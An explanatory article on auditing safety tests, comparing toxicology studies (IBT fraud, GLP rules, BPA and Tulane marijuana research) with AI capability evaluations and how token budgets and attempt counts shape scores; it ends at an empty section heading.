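# Auditing undisclosed test settings and selective reporting in safety tests of chemicals and AI systems

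## What a safety test reports and what it can omit

A safety test is an experiment to learn whether a product could do harm, usually run because a regulator, a customer or the maker must decide whether people may use it. Toxicologists test chemicals by dosing animals, and AI developers test their models by setting them dangerous tasks or trying to make them misbehave. The people who rely on the result usually read a report of the test instead of watching it. The testers reached the verdict in that report under particular *settings*, which are the choices about how to run and score a test that could have changed its result, such as the dose, the strain of rat, the version of the model or the number of attempts. If the report leaves out a setting or some of the results, its readers may trust a harmful product or reject a harmless one. Auditing a safety test means starting from the report and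 working out what the testers did.

### How a toxicology study works

The *test article* in toxicology is a substance of known identity and purity. Laboratory staff give groups of animals different daily doses, leave a control group undosed, and compare the groups on *endpoints*, which are measured outcomes such as body weight, tumours or litter size. A standard design is *Test No. 408* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose work includes harmonising test methods. The test lasts 90 days and preferably uses rats, with at least three doses and at least ten males and ten females per group, so about 80 animals including the controls. Under an earlier version of the guideline, OECD (1998), the top dose should make the animals ill without killing them and the lowest should do no visible harm.

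Regulators look to a safety test for the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which researchers saw no harmful effect. *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (Tyl, 2009) describes a study in which Rochelle Tyl's laboratory fed rats bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used to make polycarbonate plastic and can linings, at six doses from about 0.001 to 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Adult rats weighed less than the controls at 50 milligrams and above but not at 5, so 5 became the NOAEL for general toxicity. To set a safe level for people, regulators usually divide the NOAEL by a safety factor of 100. Wageningen University's *Comparison with reference value* explains this factor as ten for the difference between species times ten for the differences among humans. For BPA, that would permit 0.05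 milligrams per kilogram per day, or 3 milligrams a day for a person who weighs 60 kilograms.

A NOAEL can only be one of the doses tested, so the real threshold in Tyl's rats could lie anywhere between 5 and 50. A NOAEL also doesn't rule out effects that the study had too few animals to reveal. If a dose harms one animal in twenty, a group of twenty has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing no harmed animal.

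### How an AI safety test works

In an AI safety test, the test article is a specific version of a model together with its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Testers pick a set of tasks, for example breaking into a practice computer network, answering questions about growing a pathogen, or responding to requests the model should refuse. They use prompts, tools, extra computation or further training to get the model to show what it can do, which is called *elicitation*. Testers usually connect the model to a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools or calls it repeatedly, and they set a *token budget*, a limit on how much text it may read and write per task. A *grader*, which may be a rule, a program, another model or a person, is used to judge whether each output counts as a success. The testers then compare the score with a threshold, such as the level at which the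 developer has promised to add protections or hold the model back. The full set of these settings is the *configuration*. The developer publishes the outcome in a *system card*, its report on the model and its safety tests.

When a test measures a dangerous ability, anything that holds the model back makes it look safer. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at a hacking task on each independent attempt. Testers who allow one attempt will measure a 5% success rate, while testers who allow twenty attempts and count any success will measure 64%. The toxicologist's factor of 100 leaves some room for this kind of error, but AI testers have no agreed equivalent.

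### Four faults

If a report on that hacking task gives one of the two percentages without the number of attempts, the number of attempts is an *undisclosed setting*. Either percentage would be true but could mislead readers. Someone who reads 5% and imagines an attacker who tries many times will think the model is safer than it is, while someone who reads 64% and imagines a single attempt will think it is more dangerous.

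A setting can also be *disclosed but unsuitable*. Tyl's laboratory reported which rats it used, but Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) objected in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* that the strain was too insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone BPA acts like. They wrote that these rats need at least 50 micrograms per kilogram per day of a potent synthetic oestrogen to show the relevant effects, over 100 times what women take in oral contraceptives. Tyl replied that rats from the same supplier had responded to natural oestrogen in another study. They had, but at roughly 180 to 200 micrograms, so that study doesn't show whether they respond to low doses. An unsuitable setting can also exaggerate a danger. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority derived its limit for BPA from a rise in one type of immune cell in the spleens of mice. The German Research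 Foundation's food safety commission objected in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* that scientists don't know whether this rise happens in people and don't understand well enough what it means for health. The limits that regulators have proposed for BPA since 2006 differ by a factor of 250,000.

*Selective reporting* means publishing or submitting some studies, runs or endpoints and not others, depending on what they showed. Lianne Sheppard and colleagues re-examined a study in which researchers had deliberately dosed human volunteers with the insecticide chlorpyrifos. Their paper, *Data omission in key EPA insecticide study shows need for review* (2020), reports that the original analysis left out data and later influenced official risk assessments. Selective reporting can also make a harmless substance look toxic. If a scientist measures twenty independent endpoints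 of such a substance, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, there is a 64% chance of at least one apparent effect, and the substance will look toxic if only that endpoint is published.

The last fault is *fabrication*, the invention of results. The other three can occur without false numbers or dishonesty. A technician at one American laboratory testified that his supervisor made up rats' body weights for the weeks when nobody had weighed them. Inventing tumours, by contrast, would make a chemical look more harmful than the test had found.

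Readers need different evidence to detect each of these faults. A knowledgeable reader can spot an unsuitable setting from the report alone. To find an undisclosed setting, the reader has to notice that it is missing and ask for it. The reader can detect selective reporting only by comparing the report with a list of what the testers did, and competent fabrication only by comparing it with the original records.

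### Why the tester is usually the seller

The US Food and Drug Administration's rulebook, *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2022), defines the *sponsor* of a study as whoever initiates and pays for it, or whoever submits it to the regulator. *The Role and Responsibilities of the Sponsor* (OECD, 1998) points out that one company often fits both definitions. The law more or less ensures this, because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) specifies the data it needs to support an application to register a pesticide, and the applicant has to supply them. Tyl notes that studies that follow animals over several generations are very expensive, and it seems fair that the firm hoping to profit should pay for them.

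However, the sponsor that pays for a study also has some control over it. The protocol, the written plan of the study, must record the date the sponsor approved it. The sponsor may also supply the test article, choose some of the laboratories, comment on the draft report and stop the study before it ends, according to OECD (2020), a position paper on sponsors' influence. The laboratory is often a contractor that would like the sponsor to hire it again.

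AI developers control their own tests even more directly. Before release, the developer is normally the only party that has the model. Its staff know best how to elicit the model's abilities, and it owns or rents the computers. So it tends to choose the tasks, set the token budget, run the test and write the system card, often without a contractor, and outside testers depend on whatever access it grants. A developer wants its model to look safe, but it also wants to impress customers, and a high score on a hard task can serve as an advertisement. Academic toxicologists have an incentive to report hazards, since journal editors may find a new hazard more interesting than the absence of one.

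### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) is the worst known case of what can go wrong between a sponsor and a contract laboratory. The toxicologist Joseph Calandra founded IBT near Chicago in 1953, and at its height it ran an estimated 35 to 40 percent of all toxicology tests in the United States. FDA inspectors arrived in 1976. They found that staff had replaced dead animals with undosed ones, fabricated data, concealed that they had given the wrong compound, and destroyed records, according to slides by Donald Stump, a toxicologist at the contract laboratory Charles River (Stump, in *Good Laboratory Practices*).

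The journalist Keith Schneider gave a fuller account in *Faking It* shortly before the trial, drawing on grand jury testimony. In an animal room that staff called the Swamp, an automatic watering system sprayed the cages with cold mist. Mice drowned in their feeding troughs, and in one two-year study mortality reached 80 percent. In 1971 IBT began testing two farm chemicals on mice for the manufacturer Chemagro. The protocol called for eighteen months of feeding, but IBT killed the mice after fourteen and did not tell Chemagro for five years. According to the testimony, Paul Wright, who ran the rat toxicology section, ordered 1,000 mice to replace those that had died and told a technician to keep them out of the records.

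The study also had a *positive control*, a group of mice meant to be fed a known carcinogen to show that the test could detect cancer. Too few of them survived to show this. The technician Philip Smith testified that a manager instead took figures from another client's study, in which staff had painted a carcinogen on the animals' skin, and had Smith convert them into an equivalent dose in food. When a Canadian regulator grew suspicious and asked for the raw mortality data, Smith spent more than half his working time for four or five months inventing a list of individual animals to match the published table. An auditor who only compared the list with the table would have found no discrepancy.

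Stump reports that reviewers judged 214 of 1,205 pesticide studies from IBT acceptable. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983) reported that EPA had found 801 IBT studies invalid, on a group of 140 chemicals then on the market. A grand jury indicted Calandra, Wright and two colleagues in 1981. On October 21, 1983, a federal court in Chicago found three former IBT officials, including Wright, guilty of mail fraud and of making false statements to the government (EPA, 1983).

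Chemagro seems to have been a victim, but Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, seems to have known more. Wright had worked at Monsanto before joining IBT and later returned to Monsanto as toxicology manager. IBT's early tests of PCBs (industrial chemicals used in electrical equipment and paints) found thin eggshells and poor hatching. Company papers that emerged in later lawsuits show that Monsanto then had some of the studies repeated with samples it described as cleaned up, hoping for a higher no-effect level. In 1975 a Monsanto manager asked IBT to change "slightly tumorigenic" in a draft report to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT did. In July 1977 IBT's president told Monsanto executives that he guessed the problems in IBT's rodent studies amounted to fraud, but Monsanto was still citing the PCB studies in 1985.

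Lawsuits bring out only a selection of papers, and Monsanto's press office maintained that Wright was innocent. But federal inspectors who examined IBT's study of a Monsanto herbicide in 1978 also found strong evidence that the client knew of inaccuracies in the final report. Two of the episodes involved no invented data. One was the cleaning up of a sample, which changes the test article, and the other was the rewording of a conclusion, which leaves the numbers in the tables unchanged.

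### Good Laboratory Practice

FDA proposed rules for animal and other non-human safety studies in November 1976 and issued them in December 1978. They took effect the following June. EPA announced matching standards for pesticides and industrial chemicals eleven days after the IBT verdict. Both sets of rules are called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), and most of them seem to address something IBT did.

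Every study needs a written protocol, which the OECD calls a study plan. FDA's rule requires it to list the species, strain, number and age of the animals, the diet, each dose, the measurements and the proposed statistical methods. Any change needs a reason, a date and the signature of the study director, the one scientist responsible for the whole study. Shortening a study from eighteen months to fourteen, for example, would have to be documented this way. The records must also include the identity and purity of each batch of the test article. Staff must record observations promptly, date and initial them, and correct entries without obscuring the original.

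A *quality assurance unit*, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work in progress. It checks the final report against the raw data and signs a statement giving the dates of its inspections. The unit also keeps a master schedule of every study at the facility, indexed by test article, which can help an auditor who suspects that a study is missing. When the study closes, the raw data, protocol, specimens and report go into an archive.

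The purpose is *study reconstruction*, which means an outsider should be able to take one figure from the report, such as the average weight of the high-dose males after a year, and recalculate it from the sheets for each of those animals. Stump credits the rules with a significant improvement in data quality, though he gives no measurement of it. The rules plainly make fraud like IBT's harder to commit.

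Good laboratory practice (GLP) rules have gaps even in how they cover records. The laboratory may discard most of its material two years after FDA approves the product. FDA's inspectors may see when the quality assurance unit inspected a study, but they have no right to see what problems it found. OECD concedes in its position paper that GLP does not sufficiently cover the influence of sponsors. The paper's main remedy is for laboratories to keep their correspondence with sponsors.

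The larger limit is that, as Myers and colleagues argue, GLP does not guarantee that a study could have detected harm. The text of the rule supports them, since it requires the protocol to state the strain of rat but does not require a strain that responds to the kind of chemical under test. Tyl replies that regulatory studies also follow official test guidelines, whose endpoints experts have validated in advance, and that this is why the studies do not routinely include a positive control. That is a fair description of the system, but it relies entirely on the guideline to make sure a study can detect harm, and a guideline can lag behind the science or suit one chemical better than another.

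Two earlier GLP studies of BPA did include a positive control, the synthetic oestrogen DES, but it had no effect. Myers and colleagues conclude that the experiments failed. Tyl responds that one of the critics had recommended the DES dose, and that nobody has replicated the low-dose effect it was meant to produce. On either account, the two studies complied with GLP without showing that they could detect the effect they were testing for.

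## Checking dose, animals and controls in a toxicology study

An auditor can check an animal study in roughly the order it happened, from the bottle the substance came in to the comparison between dosed animals and controls. This order helps because a mistake over the substance or the dose can spoil even careful work that follows.

### Identity of the substance

In September 2002 George Ricaurte, Una McCann and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported in *Science* that MDMA, the drug sold as ecstasy, severely damaged dopamine neurones in monkeys and baboons. They had given the animals up to three injections of 2 milligrams per kilogram, three hours apart, to imitate a night of recreational use. Two of the ten animals died. A year later the team retracted the paper because all but one of the animals had received methamphetamine from a bottle labelled MDMA.

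The researchers found the mistake only because they could not reproduce the damage, either by giving MDMA by mouth or by repeating the original injections. They then analysed stored brain tissue from two of the original animals and found methamphetamine but no MDMA.

The published paper contained warning signs. Earlier studies of MDMA in primates had found damage mainly to serotonin neurones, whereas methamphetamine is known to damage dopamine neurones too. A death rate of one in five was also hard to reconcile with how many people take ecstasy and survive. Both are good reasons to ask which drug the animals received, though neither proves a mix-up. A sound report gives a batch number, a purity figure and a chemical analysis that the laboratory ran on its own stock. If a report gives only the supplier's name, the label on the bottle is the only evidence of what the animals received.

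Identity is harder to establish for a mixture such as marijuana. During the 1970s Robert Heath and colleagues at Tulane University exposed rhesus monkeys to marijuana smoke and reported lasting changes in their brains. *Administration of marihuana smoke and synthetic cannabinoids to monkeys* (Garey, Heath and Turner, 1980) compared the group's standard batch, containing 2.45% THC (the main psychoactive ingredient), with a batch from the local police containing 0.95%. The weaker batch had much stronger effects on the behaviour and brain waves of two monkeys. The researchers suspected that other compounds in the plant were responsible, so a THC percentage may not be enough to identify the test article.

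### Delivered dose

The *delivered dose* is the amount of a substance that reaches the animal or its blood. It can be far smaller than the amount the laboratory put into the feed or the apparatus, and a report's summary may give only the larger amount.

In the first Tulane experiment, the smoking machine delivered much less THC than people draw from the same amount of marijuana. The machine drew smoke from a pipe into a reservoir and then sent it through a tube to the monkey's nose and throat. The four most heavily exposed monkeys received the smoke of 0.82 grams of marijuana three times a day, five days a week, for six months. To measure how much THC the machine delivered, Garey and colleagues used it to burn a gram of marijuana and trapped the smoke in alcohol. They also had volunteers puff on a gram and blow the smoke into alcohol without inhaling it. The volunteers' smoke contained 25.1%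 of the THC in the pipe, while the machine's contained 3.4%. Most of the loss seems to have happened while the smoke sat in the machine. The monkeys then took in even less because they breathed shallowly and expelled the smoke as fast as they could.

The dose depends greatly on which figure is used. Three portions of 0.82 grams for a 5-kilogram monkey are equivalent, by body weight, to about 37 one-gram joints a day for a 75-kilogram man, or about five after correcting for the loss in the machine.

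Blood levels are a better measure still, because they also account for how the animal breathed. Monkeys that had smoked for months reached 76 nanograms of THC per millilitre of blood plasma after three sessions, while a chronic human smoker reached 200 to 250 after one joint. The test used for these figures also reacts to other cannabinoids, so it overstates THC. A more specific method gave 3 nanograms for a monkey new to the drug and 19 to 26 for a person new to it. The monkeys had lower levels on both methods, but an auditor who compared a monkey's figure from one method with a human figure from the other could wrongly conclude that the monkeys' levels were higher, or exaggerate how much lower they were.

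Heath, Fitzjarrell and colleagues (1980), in *Cannabis Sativa*, reported the brain findings and described the doses as "commensurate with those used by human marijuana smokers". This seems to overstate the dose in the first experiment, since their own table lists 3 to 40 nanograms for monkeys on the original machine and 15 to 150 for people. For a second experiment they built a better machine, and monkeys reached 60 to 140 nanograms with joints of only a quarter of a gram.

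Campaigners for legal marijuana say instead that the Tulane team used huge doses and concealed them. Jack Herer's book *The Emperor Wears No Clothes*, partly reproduced in Exploring Real History's *Part 7* (2017), puts the dose at the equivalent of 30 joints a day. Herer wrote that *Playboy* magazine and the campaign group NORML obtained an accurate account of the methods only in 1980, after six years of requests and a lawsuit against the government. The book credits *Playboy* with the details.

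Thirty joints is a believable figure for the amount put into the pipe, but it is several times higher than the amount that came out of the tube. Some of the claims about massive doses may also come from other experiments. A page at Erowid, an online library about drugs, describes rodent studies that used up to 200 times the dose that affects a person.

The 1980 papers do not support the charge of concealment. Heath and colleagues wrote that their monkeys needed 15 to 20 times the human dose per unit of weight, and explained why. Their figures are inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper they give the starting dose as six times the human dose, while the quantities they list work out to about twelve times. But readers can calculate the dose from those quantities. The team had also described the original machine in a 1976 book chapter.

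The complaint is stronger for 1974, when, by Herer's account, California's governor Ronald Reagan was already citing the study as proof of permanent brain damage. A later official review lists no Tulane paper on damaged brain tissue from before 1977, so outsiders seem to have had no full report of that damage to check for about three years. Readers also can't tell from the 1980 papers what the team did in any earlier experiment.

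### Dose spacing

Even when doses are measured perfectly, the choice of doses affects the NOAEL. Suppose a chemical begins to cause harm at 60 milligrams per kilogram per day, and two laboratories test it in studies that detect any harm above that level. One laboratory uses doses of 1, 10 and 100, sees harm only at 100, and reports a NOAEL of 10. The other uses 5, 50 and 500, sees harm only at 500, and reports a NOAEL of 50. Dividing by the usual safety factor of 100 gives permitted exposures of 0.1 and 0.5 milligrams per kilogram per day. The second limit is five times the first, even though both laboratories tested the same chemical and reported their results accurately.

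When doses are spaced tenfold apart, the NOAEL (the highest dose with no observed harm) can be as little as a tenth of the real threshold. The OECD's guideline for 90-day studies suggests spacing doses two- to fourfold apart and adding a dose group rather than leaving very wide gaps. An auditor can measure the gap from the list of doses by dividing the lowest harmful dose by the NOAEL. Some regulators reduce the effect of wide spacing by fitting a curve to the results from all the groups and reading off the dose that corresponds to a small, chosen increase in harm.

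The lowest and highest doses also need checking. If the lowest dose caused harm, the study has no NOAEL. If the highest dose caused none, the NOAEL is the top dose, and a reader can't tell whether the chemical is mild or the doses were too low to show harm. The search for a NOAEL also assumes that harm grows with dose, which may not hold for hormone-like chemicals. Some researchers who study BPA argue that it can cause effects at low doses that disappear at higher ones. If they are right, a study that starts high and works down to the first harmless dose could stop before reaching the low doses that have effects.

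### Route and timing

A substance's effects can depend on whether an animal swallows it, inhales it or is injected with it. For example, the gut and liver convert most swallowed BPA into a form that does not act like oestrogen, so an injection usually puts more active BPA into an adult's blood than the same dose in food. A study should either dose animals by the route through which people are exposed to the substance or report blood levels that allow a comparison.

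The Tulane team injected pure THC into a vein in two of its monkeys to avoid the smoking machine and any effect of smoke itself. It chose a dose of 0.69 milligrams per kilogram a day because this produced about the same immediate changes in behaviour and brain waves as a smoking session. Heath and colleagues called the dose low, but it was not low by weight. The human smoke in their test held 6.45 milligrams of THC from a one-gram joint. A 75-kilogram man who absorbed all of it would get less than 0.09 milligrams per kilogram, about an eighth of the monkeys' daily dose. The popular complaint about high doses therefore has some basis for the two injected monkeys.

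The results of a toxicology study can depend on when the animals were dosed and when they were examined. A chemical that disturbs the growth of an organ may do so only during a few days of pregnancy, and a dose after those days will look harmless. An animal examined an hour after its last dose may show a passing effect, while one examined months later may have recovered. The Tulane paper includes animals examined soon after a dose and animals examined months later. In most of the exposed brains, between 1% and 3% of the nerve-cell nuclei contained *inclusion bodies*, small rods or sheets of unknown significance, but in one monkey from the second experiment 23% did. That monkey had used the more efficient machine, had smoked for eight months instead of six and had rested for two months instead of eight. The researchers had also injected it with THC fifteen minutes before they killed it. They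 listed these differences, but nobody could tell from one animal which of them mattered.

### Species and strain

Two laboratory strains of one species can differ greatly in sensitivity because breeders have kept them apart for many generations. Jimmy Spearow and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1999 that young male mice of the CD-1 strain, which breeders had selected for large litters, were at least sixteen times more resistant to oestrogen than those of another common strain.

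This is why the strain of rat became so important in the dispute over BPA, although the dispute began with mice. In 1997 Frederick vom Saal's laboratory at the University of Missouri reported that male offspring of CF-1 mice given 2 or 20 micrograms of BPA per kilogram per day during pregnancy had prostates about a third heavier than those of controls. These doses were thousands of times lower than the 50 milligrams at which Rochelle Tyl's adult rats lost weight. John Ashby and colleagues at the chemical company Zeneca repeated the experiment in 1999 with the same strain and doses, and found no effect on the prostate.

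Several other studies that found no effects at low doses, including Tyl's, used the Sprague-Dawley rats that vom Saal and other critics consider insensitive to oestrogen. In response, for *Normal Sexual Development of Two Strains of Rat Exposed in Utero to Low Doses of Bisphenol A*, Helen Tinwell, Ashby and colleagues (2002) dosed pregnant Sprague-Dawley rats and rats of a Wistar-derived strain. At 20 and 100 micrograms per kilogram they saw no effect in the offspring of either strain. At 50 milligrams per kilogram, only the Wistar-derived males made less sperm. So the critics seem to be right that strain can decide a result, but changing the strain did not produce the low-dose effects they expected.

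A report on a study that used a poorly chosen strain will usually name the strain, as the GLP rules require, but cite no evidence that the strain responds to the kind of chemical under test. The auditor should look for such evidence in animals from the same supplier, at a dose near the one of interest.

### Group size

When none of the dosed animals shows harm, it is easy to work out how much harm the study could have missed. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance that all *n* animals escape it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the true rate:

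*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When no animal in a group shows a given harm, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate of that harm is 13.9% for 20 animals and 5.8% for 50. Finding no cases in 20 animals is therefore compatible with a harm that affects about one in seven. A laboratory would need 299 animals without a case to bring the bound below 1%. Toxicologists partly compensate by using high doses, which should make a rare harm more common.

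The right *n* is the number of independent animals examined for a given endpoint, which may be smaller than the number dosed because some animals die early and some tissues go unexamined. The dropped data in the chlorpyrifos study show why auditors should count the animals in every table. Pups from one litter aren't independent, since they share a mother and much else, so the litter is usually the right unit to count when a study doses pregnant animals.

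Small groups can also make a harmful effect look better established than it is. At Tulane, Heath and colleagues measured the gap between connected nerve cells in brain tissue from five monkeys. In one brain region, the gap averaged about 276 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in a monkey that had smoked marijuana heavily and 278 in one injected with the drug. It averaged 202 to 206 in a monkey that had breathed smoke without cannabinoids and in two unexposed monkeys. The researchers measured 120 gaps per monkey in that region, which makes each average precise and the difference look overwhelming. But the sample size for testing the drug's effect is the number of monkeys, and only two were exposed to it, compared with three that were not. If marijuana had no effect and the five averages were ordered by chance, the two exposed monkeys would still have the two widest gaps one time in ten.

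### Endpoints

Heath's 1980 paper contains no count of dead brain cells, although popular accounts give that impression and Herer's book describes one. The six brains the team examined looked normal under an ordinary microscope. Changes appeared only under an electron microscope, and they included damage to the membranes on which cells make proteins, as well as the wider gaps and the inclusion bodies. Electrodes deep in the brain also picked up abnormal activity that lasted for months, while scalp recordings showed no lasting change. These findings might matter, but their implications for the animal's health are much less clear than those of cell death.

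The US Institute of Medicine reviewed the work in 1982, in the National Academies' *Effects of Marijuana on the Brain*. It objected that the microscope findings rested mainly on two small brain areas in three treated monkeys, with a fourth added in the last paper. The Tulane team had hidden the animals' identities from the people who measured the photographs, but apparently not from those who prepared the tissue and took the photographs. A difference in preparation, or in the choice of what to photograph, could therefore have been mistaken for an effect of the drug. One of the reported changes, a clumping of the tiny sacs that hold chemical messengers, also occurs in normal brains. Nobody had repeated the studies. The Institute did not list hidden doses among its objections. It concluded that the studies could not serve as evidence of structural damage, but it did not rule damage out and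 asked for more research.

A larger federal study followed at the National Center for Toxicological Research in Arkansas. It divided 62 young male rhesus monkeys into four groups (Leveritt 1993, *Reefer Madness*). One group of 16 breathed marijuana smoke every day for a year, at a dose the researchers considered equivalent to four or five human joints a day. Another 16 breathed it two days a week. A third group breathed smoke without THC, and the fourth breathed no smoke. The daily dose was close to the five joints that reached the heaviest smokers at Tulane, so weaker exposure is unlikely to explain a different result.

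Seven months after the last exposure, according to Erowid, researchers instead found no change in the structure of the hippocampus (a region important for memory), in the size or number of its cells, or in their connections. Another Erowid page mentions a study of more than 30 monkeys at the research institute SRI International that also found no structural change, but SRI's researchers had not published it when the page was written.

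If smoke at this dose altered every monkey's brain, as the Tulane results suggested, the federal study should have detected the changes. The study is weaker evidence against a rare reaction. Finding no harm in sixteen animals would still leave an upper bound of 17% on the rate of harm, and the researchers killed only some of their monkeys for examination.

The same study found an effect that brain tissue would not have revealed. Monkeys that smoked, daily or at weekends, worked less hard for banana-flavoured pellets than the controls did. Nearly all recovered within two or three months of stopping. One did not recover fully, and it also did badly on a test of distinguishing coloured lights, for reasons the researchers could not find. Someone who read only their paper on general health would have concluded that the monkeys were healthy. An auditor should therefore list the endpoints a study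 measured and ask which plausible harms they leave out.

### Controls

A *negative control* group goes through the same procedure as the dosed animals but without the substance. In the first Tulane experiment, two monkeys breathed smoke from marijuana without its cannabinoids, on the same schedule as the heaviest smokers. This group is the best answer to another popular criticism, that the monkeys suffocated. For instance, The Outline's *Youngs don’t have to worry about smoking too much weed* states that the smoke came through gas masks and that asphyxiation killed the brain cells.

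Carbon monoxide or lack of oxygen is an unlikely explanation for the damage in the first experiment, even with so few animals. Either should also have affected the monkeys on placebo smoke, but they showed no changes in brain activity. The team examined only one placebo brain under the electron microscope, and it looked normal. The injected monkeys did show changes, although they had no smoke. Heath and colleagues also wrote that blood gases stayed within the normal range, but they printed no values.

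The second experiment is harder to defend on this point. Its machine did use a mask and forced the monkey to draw in the smoke and hold it. The researchers supplied oxygen between puffs but ran no placebo group on that machine. The monkey with inclusion bodies in 23% of its nuclei came from this experiment.

When a study finds no harm, the auditor should check the positive control. Ashby's 1999 experiment was one of the two BPA studies in which the positive control had no effect. Ashby instead drew attention to the untreated animals. In a 2004 paper, *Natural Variability and the Influence of Concurrent Control Values*, Ashby and colleagues argued that organ weights in control groups drift from one study to the next. A control group that happens to have light prostates can make a harmless dose look active. The warning is fair, but a group with unusually heavy prostates can also hide an effect.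 Careful researchers compare their controls with those from their laboratory's earlier studies.

Even when a positive control works, critics may still dispute a negative result. In a 2010 study, Bryce Ryan, Earl Gray and colleagues at the US Environmental Protection Agency gave pregnant rats of another strain, Long-Evans, either BPA or the synthetic oestrogen used in contraceptive pills. The oestrogen caused malformations in female offspring at 5 micrograms per kilogram per day, while BPA had no effect at 2 to 200 micrograms per kilogram per day. Vom Saal and others replied that the rats were not sensitive enough, because this oestrogen dose is still about ten times what a woman on the pill takes. Their general point is sound, because a positive control shows only that a test can detect an effect as large as the one the control produced, and the test may still miss a weaker effect. But a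 critic who keeps demanding a more sensitive animal can dismiss any negative result, so it is reasonable to ask before the experiment starts what response to the positive control would be enough.

### Results that divide by funder

Vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted the published animal studies of low-dose BPA in *An Extensive New Literature Concerning Low-Dose Effects of Bisphenol A* (2005). Of the 104 studies with government funding, 94 reported effects, compared with none of the 11 with industry funding, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

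The two sets of studies also differed in their settings, so it does not follow that companies falsified or buried results. Vom Saal and Hughes themselves pointed out that many of the negative studies used the insensitive rats, and that some industry-funded ones disregarded a failed positive control. Tyl argues in industry's defence that it pays mainly for large guideline studies with many dose groups, while university laboratories run smaller, exploratory ones. Counting studies that report any significant effect gives a chance finding in a small study the same weight as a study of hundreds of animals.

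Both explanations may be partly true, and the count can't separate them. An auditor can separate them better by comparing studies with the same strain, dose and endpoint but different funders. A government agency ran Ryan and Gray's experiment, and its positive control responded, so its failure to find an effect is hard to attribute to industry funding. The US government later tried to settle more of the dispute with a joint programme, CLARITY-BPA, in which university and government scientists studied animals from the same experiment.

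## Checking how much effort an AI test allowed

An AI tester who allows too little effort can miss what a model can do, just as a toxicologist who gives too small a dose can miss a chemical's harm. Effort here covers the computation a model may use on each task, the number of attempts that the model or its attacker gets, and elicitation, which is the work testers do to draw out the model's abilities. An auditor needs to know all three before comparing a score with a safety threshold.

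Computation in an AI test is only partly comparable to dose. Illness in the animals sets a natural limit on a toxicologist's top dose, but computation has no equivalent limit. AI testers stop when they run out of money or patience, and falling prices keep increasing the amount of computation they can use. In a test called MirrorCode, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens (words or fragments of words) to make progress on it that earlier models could not, according to *More compute, more capability* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

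More effort can make a model look better or worse, whereas a higher dose can only make a chemical look worse. A model allowed more effort scores higher at programming, which customers like, and at hacking, which worries regulators. The same model also looks more vulnerable when an attacker gets more attempts. A developer could therefore make its model look better by allowing more effort on the benchmarks it advertises than on its safety tests, so it is worth comparing the effort allowed on each within a system card.

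### Token budgets

A token budget is hard to interpret without the rule for counting tokens. At each step of a long task, a model rereads the conversation so far. Developers store this repeated text, known as cached input, and it takes less computation to process than new text. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes budgets of 100 million tokens per task, with cached input counted in full. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes a budget of 5 million, with cached input counted at one tenth and the model's output counted double. A run with 4.5 million cached input tokens, 400,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would use 5 million tokens under the first rule and 1.05 million under the second.

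In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI measured how much the compute budget changes a model's score. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added AISI's existing results from two hacking tests. In total, the study covered 12 models and seven benchmarks, but only two models were tested on all seven.

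Each model ran five times on every task under each set of conditions, with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens per run. When a conversation grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. On the five main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers to one task. In half of those runs, the software reported after each submission whether the answer was right. In the other half, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

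| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

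The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only twelve problems, so each problem changes the score by about eight points. The size of a gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI's own summary of this work reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points because they start from the largest budgets in common use. Both results are fair, but a reader's view of how much budgets matter in software would depend heavily on which one they saw.

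Token budgets greatly affected the results of hacking tests. One of the two tests contains 71 *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which the model must break into a practice system and find hidden text. All ten models that took it were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

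A cap on tokens tends to cut off the hardest tasks first. Across hacking and software tasks, AISI found that the computation a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week's work billions. The study's other hacking test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a cap below 30 million tokens.

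McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound because they used one simple scaffold and no elaborate search methods. But their scoring was generous in one respect, since they counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way to tell which one. This seems reasonable for hacking, because an intruder can see whether a break-in worked, but a patient given several pieces of medical advice can't tell which is right. When the researchers counted only a run's first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on the medical one.

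### AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens

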